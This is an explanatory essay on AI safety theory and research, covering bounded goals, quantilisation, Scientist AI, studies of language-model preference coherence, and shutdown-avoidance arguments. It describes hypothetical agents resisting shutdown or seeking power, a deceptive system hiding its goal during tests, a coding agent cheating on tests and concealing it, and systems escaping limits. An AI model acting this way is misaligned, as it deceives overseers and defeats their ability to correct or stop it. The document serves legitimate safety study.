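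Yudkowsky thinks much of the optimism about bounded systems comes from switching examples. Optimists imagine a system that designs factories made of proteins when asked how powerful it will be, but one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it will be. This is a fair warning, but his argument depends on politics as well as on how minds work. Someone who expects governments to restrain the most dangerous projects doesn't need a pivotal act, and could be satisfied with safe systems that design medicines.

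### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky accepted that some hard tasks might be safe. He asked Ngo to imagine that aliens would rescue us in return for a proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory that he treated as only slightly beyond human reach. A shallow mind might be enough for this if it learned a huge number of simple patterns by setting itself problems, then searched through combinations of them until it found a proof. It wouldn't need to understand mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view didn't rule it out. He also thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't agentic than to build other powerful systems safely. He said that if a proof could save the world, he would immediately start working on that instead.

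He thought science was more dangerous than mathematics, partly because a computer can check a proof, while people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world and often have to plan experiments to distinguish between them. He granted that a system that only analysed data it had not helped collect would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

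He even allowed that a collection of shallow patterns might form a system that could design microscopic machines without noticing the people around it. He called this "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles" but didn't expect it to happen.

After these concessions, the remaining disagreement is about which tasks are safe and whether any of them matter enough. The answer depends partly on how systems improve. Soares expected a sharp change. He thought that systems built from shallow patterns would neither save us nor kill us, and that the real difficulties would begin when systems could make deep plans. Shah expected the patterns to become gradually less shallow. If Shah is right, systems may do valuable work for a long time with only a little deep planning.

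### Why a limited goal doesn't limit effort

A system may put unbounded effort into a bounded task. Soares (2017) illustrated this in a talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Its goal looks modest because it gets nothing for extra water.

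But if the broom maximises expected utility, it maximises the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose this probability is already 99.9%, and some doubt remains because the cauldron might have a slow leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If another bucket would raise the probability to 99.95%, the broom gains 0.0005 in expected utility by fetching it. It loses nothing, because its utility function doesn't include effort or wet floors. It would also gain from posting a guard or enchanting a second broom, and it stops only when nothing it can do would raise the probability further.

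Mickey cares about other things, and in Soares's version a flooded workshop is worth −10 to him. If the extra bucket raises the chance of a flood by one percentage point, it lowers Mickey's expected utility by 0.1, which is 200 times the broom's gain. Like the house-painting robot, the broom also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Soares adds that a system with a bounded goal can have parts with open-ended goals, such as a part that keeps trying to use the computer's memory more efficiently. If developers don't know what such parts are doing, giving the whole system a safe goal may not be enough to make it safe.

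The argument assumes that the broom maximises and that its effort carries no penalty. Researchers have tried to change one assumption or the other to give the instruction "don't try too hard" a precise meaning.

### Satisficing

An agent satisfices if it accepts any option that is good enough. A satisficing broom might accept any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron. If three buckets give a 97% chance, the broom has no reason to fetch a fourth.

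But the broom has no reason to avoid flooding the workshop, either. A plan that floods it and has a 99.99% chance of success also passes the test, and the broom may pick whichever passing plan it finds first. The usual objection, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) repeats, is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that can be a very effective way to reach the threshold.

A modest target can also conflict with what people want. If the cauldron has to be full at midnight and Mickey plans to empty it at eleven, every plan that passes the test may involve keeping Mickey away from it.

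### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful rule called quantilisation. It starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some behaviour that people trust, such as what a human worker would do. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formula:

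- Q(a) = D(a)/q, if action a is in the top fraction q;
- Q(a) = 0, if it isn't.

An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it tends toward choosing the best action possible under the base distribution.

Suppose Mickey has watched many apprentices fill cauldrons. Their habits form the base distribution:

| What the apprentice does | Share of apprentices | Chance the cauldron is full | Damage |
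|---|---|---|---|
| Enchants an army of brooms | 0.1% | 99.99% | 1,000 |
| Fills it and checks for leaks | 9.9% | 99.9% | 0 |
| Fills it and leaves | 60% | 95% | 0 |
| Forgets about it | 30% | 0% | 0 |

With q = 0.1, the first two actions make up the top tenth. The quantiliser divides their probabilities by 0.1, so it enchants an army 1% of the time and fills and checks 99% of the time.

| | Chance of an army | Chance the cauldron is full | Average damage |
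|---|---|---|---|
| Typical apprentice | 0.1% | 67% | 1 |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.1 | 1% | 99.9% | 10 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 99.99% | 1,000 |

The quantiliser is almost as reliable as the maximiser and does a hundredth of the damage. More generally, it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If c(a) ≥ 0 is a cost that the utility function leaves out, then

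E[c] under Q ≤ (1/q) × E[c] under D.

Here the limit is ten times the apprentices' average damage, and the quantiliser causes exactly that much. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick will probably be fine, but someone who searches for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one every time.

Carey shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how much good the utility function can leave out. Otherwise, large benefits could offset equally large harms in the apprentices' average, and the quantiliser might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

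Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple games in which the agent's score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a car got points for being far to the right, so a maximiser (an agent trained to maximise its score) sat on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In another, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, and the maximiser fell over. In pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. By the designer's standard, quantilisers based on human play did better than the maximisers in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation of the human players only with the robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

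### Where quantilisation runs out

The method's main weakness is its dependence on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from. Hard tasks make this problem worse. Suppose only one in a billion of the actions a person might try would solve a problem. A quantiliser with q = 1/1,000,000 then succeeds at most once in a thousand attempts. To succeed reliably, it needs a q of about one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows hidden harm up to a billion times that of the base distribution. Quantilisation is therefore most reassuring for tasks that people can already do fairly well.

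The limit also grows when the agent makes many choices. If it quantilises ten times with q = 0.1, some sequences of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave badly in repeated games. Applying the rule once to a whole plan avoids this multiplication, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

Quantilisers may also seek power if the base distribution is poor. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses them among other decision rules. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, all equally likely in the base distribution, and the agent has been switched off in only one of them. With q = 0.1, it picks its favourite. If we consider every way of shuffling its utilities among the outcomes, the agent is still running in its favourite outcome in nine out of ten cases. A distribution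 based on human behaviour should be safer, because people don't usually fight to keep a machine running.

MIRI thinks a quantiliser would be unlikely to build a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. But the quantiliser doesn't value having a safe successor, and *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds new agents.

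It isn't clear how to train a quantiliser either, and a participant in a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought called this an open problem. An easy approximation is to have a trained model propose N actions and take the best. No action is then more than N times as likely as it was for the model alone, so ten proposals give the same limit as q = 0.1. But the model itself must still be trustworthy.

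### Short horizons

Developers could also restrict how far ahead an agent plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one way to make agents less dangerous, because a system that plans only a short way ahead is less able to form complicated and dangerous plans.

Suppose the broom could spend ten minutes digging a channel from the river, which would fill the cauldron faster than buckets could. If the broom considers only the next five minutes, digging is never worthwhile. Gathering money, computers or influence also usually takes effort now and brings benefits later, so a short-sighted agent has less reason to do it.

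A short-sighted agent differs from Ngo's laboratory system, which loses track of a long task because it can't follow it. The short-sighted agent might have an excellent memory but place no value on what happens later, so its safety doesn't depend on forgetting.

The main weakness of this view is that hard bounded tasks also require steps that are useful only later. A mathematician may spend a month on a minor result because the main proof will need it. Developers can reward a short-sighted agent for progress, but someone or something then has to judge which steps will help later. If that judge looks far ahead, the agent's short-sighted choices will serve a long-term plan. Hudson's corrigible agent works like this, since the reward for each step includes a prediction of what that step will eventually achieve. Some harmful acts also take very little time, such as deleting a hospital's records,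 which may need only one command.

### A cost on reasoning

The broom kept fetching water because it lost no points for effort. Suppose it loses 0.001 points for each minute of thinking or working, and another trip to the well takes one minute. The trip would raise the probability of a full cauldron by only 0.0005, so it is no longer worth making. The broom can never gain more than 1 point, so the penalty also keeps it from choosing any plan that it expects to take more than 1,000 minutes.

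This does limit effort, but only the effort that the designer counts. If the broom spends one minute enchanting a second broom and the second broom's time isn't counted, it can get as much work done as it likes. An AI system might do the same by starting a program on someone else's computer. The designer also has to set the right penalty for effort, because the broom will give up on the task if the penalty is too high and go back to fetching water if it is too low.

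A more basic difficulty is that finding a way around the limits may take less thought than the task. A system with enough time to prove a difficult theorem may have plenty of time to notice a password left in a file. Bengio and colleagues instead expect more dangerous plans to need more computing power, which would make a tight limit on it protective. But a penalty on reasoning in general applies equally to every thought, so it can't rule out a system spending 1% of its thinking on harmful plans, which Yudkowsky considered lethal.

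### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, and his colleagues would prefer to build AI that is not an agent. Their proposal, Scientist AI, would explain what people observe and answer questions about it without trying to make anything happen.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The weight of a theory T is proportional to

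P(data | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits),

so a theory counts for more if it fits the data well and is short. To answer a question, the system averages over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, T) × P(T | data).

Suppose two theories explain the results of a drug trial equally well. One implies that the drug is harmless. The other takes two more bits to state and implies that the drug will kill 10% of a certain group of patients. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimated risk for those patients is (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 2%. A system that used only the simpler theory would estimate the risk as zero.

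Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it could affect the world only through its answers, and its training would be designed to give it no preference about how things turn out. Each question would have exactly one correct probability, so a fully trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. If a forecast could influence the event it predicted, such as an election, people could ask what would happen if the system didn't exist.

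This proposal limits coherence only in the AI's goals. An ideal Scientist AI would have perfectly coherent beliefs, but no preferences and no aim that carries over from one question to the next. Because it can learn from data that others have collected, it also resembles the system Yudkowsky thought might be less dangerous than an active scientist.

But people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result, and asking again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which is essentially Yudkowsky's objection to the hypothetical planner. They suggest having another copy check the questions and answers, and withhold any answer that is too likely to cause harm. They would use the same check on other developers' agents, provided the checker was at least as capable as the agent. They add that laws and treaties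 would also be necessary, since technical means alone can't prevent misuse.

It is also uncertain whether anyone can build the system as described. The guarantee that each question has one answer applies to perfect training, which real training only approximates. Researchers had tested the methods for weighing theories only in narrow fields and with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing language model as a checker, which would give weaker guarantees. Scientist AI would also help design experiments, which Yudkowsky regards as a form of planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that people can derive good experiments from the system's predictions without training it to pursue a goal.

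### What each view predicts

If Ngo is right, a system's habits should depend heavily on what its training rewarded. AI systems should therefore surpass people in mathematics and much of science while they are still poor at long schemes. A system trained on day-long tasks should get confused on tasks that last months. When a system oversteps its limits, it should usually be because its training encouraged something such as getting results by any available route. Ngo's view gives little reason to think that systems are safe if developers deliberately train them to work alone for weeks. AI systems' time horizon on software tasks is already within the range he imagined for his laboratory system.

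Yudkowsky's view predicts that the abilities will develop together. A system that became very good at hard technical work would also be good at things nobody trained it to do, including understanding its operators and getting past security. It would pursue tasks over longer periods than it was trained on, and treat restrictions as obstacles more often as the tasks got harder. If it also maximised as the broom does, it would keep checking its work and gathering resources after the task was almost certainly finished.

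If Bengio and colleagues are right, a system without goals could match an agent in much of science, and making it more capable would make its answers more accurate without making it more inclined to act.

A system that does nothing but prove theorems wouldn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky accepts that one might be possible. His view would be weakened if systems designed new physical technology, or did alignment research better than people can, without trying to get around their limits. A system that breaks out of a test to finish its task fits his view, but it counts against Ngo's only if training hadn't already rewarded that kind of resourcefulness.

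## Do more capable AI systems become more coherent?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to become more coherent as they learn to solve harder problems. Studies of existing language models seem to conflict on whether this happens. In one study, more capable models have more coherent preferences. In another they don't, and in a third, larger models' mistakes sometimes vary more from one attempt to the next. Much of the conflict disappears once we separate preference coherence from error-incoherence, but the two studies of preferences still disagree.

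### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B". A model may favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

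They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. In the method they used, known as a Thurstonian model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability, so that Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 2, a horse 1 and ten dollars 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The AI should then choose the kayak over the horse 84% of the time, the horse over the money 84% of the time, and the kayak over the money 98% of the time. If it usually took the money instead of the kayak, no set of averages would fit its choices.

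A system can fail this test because utility here can depend only on the outcome, unlike the utility function of Shah's twitching robot. Circular choices therefore make the fit worse.

The fit improved steadily with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and checked them for circular preferences. Random choices would make a quarter of these triples circular, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice form a circle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

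These rankings seem to hold across different ways of asking. GPT-4o ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages and when asked in the middle of a software task. The researchers could also predict a large model's utilities from its internal activity almost as well as they could by fitting them to its answers.

It is less clear that the larger models' preferences are more complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. But a model that picks each option half the time may be indifferent between them, which completeness allows, or it may have a preferential gap, and its decisiveness would be the same in either case.

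One of their results even suggests that more capable models are less coherent in one respect. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum one to sixty months later. As models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve described their choices better and an exponential curve described them worse. With a hyperbolic curve, value drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a sum due in n months is worth its face value divided by 1 + 0.1n. Then $1,080 in a month is worth only about $982, so the agent prefers $1,000 now. But if both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $470 and $455, and the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. When the year is up, it will change its mind, much as Nadia does about her cigarettes. The researchers didn't look for such reversals, but a model that always applied the same curve would have them.

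A model's choices on a questionnaire are weak evidence of what it will do. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest gave the answer with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny any such preference if asked directly. A utility function can therefore fit a model's answers in one format even when its answers in another format contradict them.

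### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

If you prefer a decent generator to a bicycle, you should also prefer an excellent generator to the bicycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether language models meet this condition. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. They kept the 100 ladders on which another AI model reliably recognised the intended order.

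Each rung then competed against 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. Suppose the seven generators win 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20 against the bicycle. This series fails because the fifth generator is better than the fourth but wins less often. The main score is the share of a model's 3,000 series that contain no such dip:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
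| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

The average score across all 16 set-ups was about 60%. Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 60% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning before answering helped the GPT models a lot but made GLM-4.5 worse.

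When the models chose between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Some of them therefore had circular preferences: they preferred the fifth generator to the fourth, the fourth generator to the bicycle, and the bicycle to the fifth generator.

The score makes the models look more disorderly than they are, because a single dip fails a whole series. Seven rungs have six steps between them, so if dips occurred independently, an average score of 60% would mean that about 92% of steps had no dip. A series can also fail without any circular preference. If the fourth generator beats the bicycle 19 times out of 20 and the fifth beats it 18 times, the series fails even though the model prefers both generators to the bicycle.

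The score can also overstate a model's coherence, because a model that always chose the generator, however bad it was, would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its win rates also changed unusually little from rung to rung. With reasoning on, a statistical test found a clear trend in only 58% of its series, compared with an average of 77% for all set-ups. A flat win rate isn't necessarily a fault, because the rate should stay flat when the other statement is much better or much worse than every rung.

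Ajayi and colleagues found the fewest dips on ladders about life and species, and many more on those about religion and personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the study included only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion.

### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' moral judgements are transitive. They gave five models short descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, and had them choose the worse wrong in every pair. The researchers read each model's probability for each answer before it had written anything, so it could not reason first.

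Five models chose between the 21 possible pairs of seven wrongs, at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which produced 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, a single ranking fitted every pair in the weak sense that the model gave at least a 50% probability to the answer the ranking implied. Only 8 sets passed at a 90% threshold, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking about once in 416 attempts, so 36 consistent sets out of 60 is far from random. But the rankings were unstable. In 26 of 30 comparisons, presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed either the ranking or which preferences were circular. In one case, Grok's ranking was almost reversed.

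When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. The four rankings were almost the same, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Yet these averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact. A small example shows how it can happen with three wrongs, A, B and C:

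| | A is worse than B | B is worse than C | A is worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order of presentation | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reverse order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The judgements in the first row form a circle, because the model usually treats A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A. The second row forms a circle in the other direction. Averaging the two rows gives a consistent ranking that the model never used.

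### How a good fit and a failed ladder can occur together

Averaging may explain part of the difference between these studies. Mazeika and colleagues pooled the two orders of presentation. This is a sensible way to remove a bias towards the first option, but a model in use usually receives its options in only one order. Unlike Wasson and colleagues, they didn't average over different descriptions, so there was less room for an artifact.

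The distance between options probably matters more. Suppose a model ranks 500 outcomes correctly, except that it swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. It gets only 250 of the 124,750 pairs wrong, so the true ranking still predicts 99.8% of its choices. The model would do very badly on a ladder, which consists of near neighbours. Mazeika and colleagues asked more often about outcomes with similar utilities, which made their test harder than this one, but their list still ranged from ten dollars to an asteroid strike.

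The studies' tests of consistency also differ in strictness. Seven wrongs form 35 triples, and a single circular triple makes a ranking impossible. If each triple independently had a 1% chance of being circular, a set of seven would have no circular triples 0.99³⁵ ≈ 70% of the time. So the 60% that Wasson and colleagues found is fairly close to what we might expect from models with very few circular preferences. The comparison is rough, because circular triples tend to occur together.

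Even the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows an option with a higher average utility to be chosen less often. Suppose the bicycle has an average utility of 0 and the fourth generator 1, each with a variance of 0.5. The generator is then chosen over the bicycle 84% of the time. If the fifth generator has a higher average, 1.2, but a variance of 1.75, it is chosen over the bicycle only Φ(1.2/1.5) = 79% of the time.

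These results suggest that more capable models are better at ranking very different outcomes, but not that they reliably get better at fine distinctions. This partly fits Yudkowsky's forecast that a cleverer machine's inconsistencies will be harder for us to notice. But he based the forecast on the idea that inconsistency wastes resources, and these models were not trained to manage a stock of kayaks and lose nothing by answering a questionnaire about kayaks inconsistently. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. If so, the models' orderly preferences may come from what people have written about good and bad outcomes, and would tell us little about whether pressure against waste makes a mind coherent.

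### The theory that smarter agents are less coherent

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. People, for example, are the most intelligent animals we know of, and they often change their aims and undermine their own plans.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey. Four people listed 60 entities between them, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five raters ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence.

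The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* observed that the first two descriptions favour anything with one simple aim, such as a thermostat, while only the third is about parts that work against each other. A person who keeps bees and sings in a choir has no single aim, but the two interests needn't interfere with each other. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that people may mistake behaviour they don't understand for incoherence. For example, a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we can't follow its reasons.

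Even if the hot mess theory is right, it may not make powerful AI safer. Sohl-Dickstein allowed that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it directs coherently. If ability rises from 100 to 300 while that share falls from 80% to 50%, effectiveness still rises from 80 to 150. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* added that developers train for overall competence, which includes coherence. The commenter argued that being less coherent would make it harder for a system to take over the world, but also harder for it to compete in the marketplace. The commenter was planning for AI systems about as messy as people, and denied that most work on AI risk assumes they will be more coherent than that.

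### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and four co-authors then looked for a measure that didn't depend on opinion. In the resulting paper, Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The idea is that a system pursuing the wrong goal will go wrong the same way each time, while a confused system will go wrong in different ways.

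Suppose a model writes a program ten times and the program passes a test in eight of those runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8 and the target is 1. Then

- Bias² = (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- Variance = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- Error = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2
- Error-incoherence = 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%

The result is the same as the pass rate, and this is true of any single test that the model sometimes fails. When there are several tests, we divide the total variance by the total error:

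| | Pass rate on test 1 | Pass rate on test 2 | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model Y | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model Z | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Models X and Y fail equally often, but X always fails the same test. In this coding example, error-incoherence is the chance that, if we pick one of a model's failures at random and run the model again, the new run will pass that test.

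Hägele and colleagues used this version for SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs that models try to fix. They used a related formula, based on the probabilities of the answers, for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science), and a safety set that included questions about whether the model would accept being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The researchers also trained their own small networks on an artificial task.

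### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and software tasks by how many actions it took. The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with more reasoning or more actions.

Models also tend to reason longer about harder questions. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought this made the result obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes of every kind. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. On a single test, error-incoherence falls as the test gets harder, because it equals the pass rate. A hard question can also have one tempting wrong answer that a model gives every time.

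To separate length from difficulty, the researchers compared runs on the same question, grouping them by whether they used more or less reasoning than the median. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence. Another critic on LessWrong suggested that the questions themselves could explain this. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a longer argument can support more of them. Long runs would then reach more varied answers even if the extra reasoning didn't make the model less consistent.

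With a setting that lets models reason for longer, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so more reasoning didn't always come with more scatter. The researchers suspect that models use some of the extra reasoning to catch mistakes.

Averaging several answers had a much larger effect. Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, so its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging four independent answers divides the variance by four, to 0.075, and leaves the bias unchanged. Error-incoherence falls to 0.075 / 0.175 = 43%. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a file.

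### The mixed results for larger models

The results for size are less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more error-incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions. The length of a model's reasoning predicted error-incoherence much better than its size did.

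In the artificial task, networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the small networks weren't good enough to reach the right point, rather than aiming at a different one. Bias of this kind comes from a lack of ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a goal of its own. The largest of these networks had about five million parameters, which is tiny compared with any modern language model.

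RobertM also complains that the abstract emphasises the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, though incoherence stayed level or fell in most of the experiments on model size. For example, as Gemma 3 models got larger, their incoherence on MMLU fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. This criticism seems fair, since the experiments don't show that larger models are generally more error-incoherent. They do, however, count against the idea that size alone makes errors more consistent.

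### What error-incoherence leaves open

RobertM's more basic objection is that a nearly perfect agent could count as extremely incoherent, for the same reason that the laboratory balance scored as more incoherent than the bathroom scale. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100%, but it could pursue a dangerous goal very effectively.

A deceptive system might also hide that goal by answering test questions as well as it could. Its few errors would then be unintended, and it would look incoherent and harmless during testing. Another commenter noted that good strategies are sometimes random. An expert poker player varies when she bluffs, so she would score worse on a measure that treats variation as error.

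One commenter partly defended the paper. If a system had excellent general abilities and the wrong goal, its failures should usually be consistent, because it would know the best way to reach that goal and keep choosing it. For example, a game-playing agent whose designers wanted it to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, and it failed consistently. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against this kind of misalignment. The commenter called this evidence extremely weak about much more capable systems, which seems right, since the paper tested models from 2025 on tasks where they had little to gain by deceiving anyone.

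*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length but argues that the measure lumps together at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. Anyone trying to prevent accidents would need to know which kind a system is prone to.

Hägele and colleagues accepted some of RobertM's criticism and agreed that they had overstated what their results imply for superintelligence. They also named two other kinds of coherence they hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single run are consistent with one another. They later renamed their measure error-incoherence. In their revised blog post, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and describe the result about long tasks as their most robust finding.

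Consistency within a run matters a great deal for safety. Suppose a coding agent cheats in one run out of ten, and when it does, it plans the cheating carefully and hides the evidence. If we score each run by whether the agent was honest, its error-incoherence is 90%. The cheating looks like an occasional accident across runs, even though the agent pursues a single aim throughout the run in which it cheats.

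The paper's conclusion also depends on training systems on the right objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. Better models may close the first gap, but getting better at the objective can't be expected to close the second. If developers reward a coding agent for passing tests when they want working software, a more capable agent may find a way to pass the tests every time without writing software that works. Its variance would then approach zero while its bias remained. The researchers worry that errors of this kind would come to dominate, so they too expect capable systems to fail consistently when their training objective is wrong.

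AI systems can get better at sustaining long tasks while their error-incoherence rises. Another commenter on RobertM's post found it ridiculous to suggest that AI was becoming less coherent while companies competed to build systems that could sustain ever longer tasks. But suppose a new model passes an hour-long task 90% of the time and its predecessor passed it 10% of the time. The new model is probably better at keeping to the task, yet by the formula for a single test, its error-incoherence is 90%, up from its predecessor's 10%. Neither the pass rate nor error-incoherence measures orchestration, the kind of coherence that Yudkowsky expects training on hard problems to produce. Of the studies described here, only Sohl-Dickstein's survey covered orchestration, and its results were the opinions of six people.

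## Does coherence lead to power-seeking and resistance to shutdown?

To predict whether a coherent AI system will resist shutdown, we have to assume something about what it values, because any behaviour, even the twitching robot's, fits some utility function. Several researchers have tried to assume as little as possible by asking what a coherent agent would do under most of the goals it could have.

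### Counting goals in a small tree

The best-known answer comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019). The agent in the paper moves between states, gets a reward that depends only on its current state, and always follows the best possible policy. The restriction on reward excludes utility functions like the twitching robot's.

Suppose a gardening robot is standing at the back door, and its owner is about to switch it off. It has two options:

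- let her do it, and stay off
- go into the garden for good, and settle at
  - the pond
  - the shed
  - the gate

There are 24 ways to assign hourly rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states (off, pond, shed and gate), one to each. To maximize its long-run average reward, the robot heads for whichever state is worth 4. That state is "off" in 6 of the 24 cases and somewhere in the garden in the other 18, so the robot avoids shutdown under three quarters of these reward functions. This is because three of the four final states are in the garden, not because the robot has a special dislike of being off.

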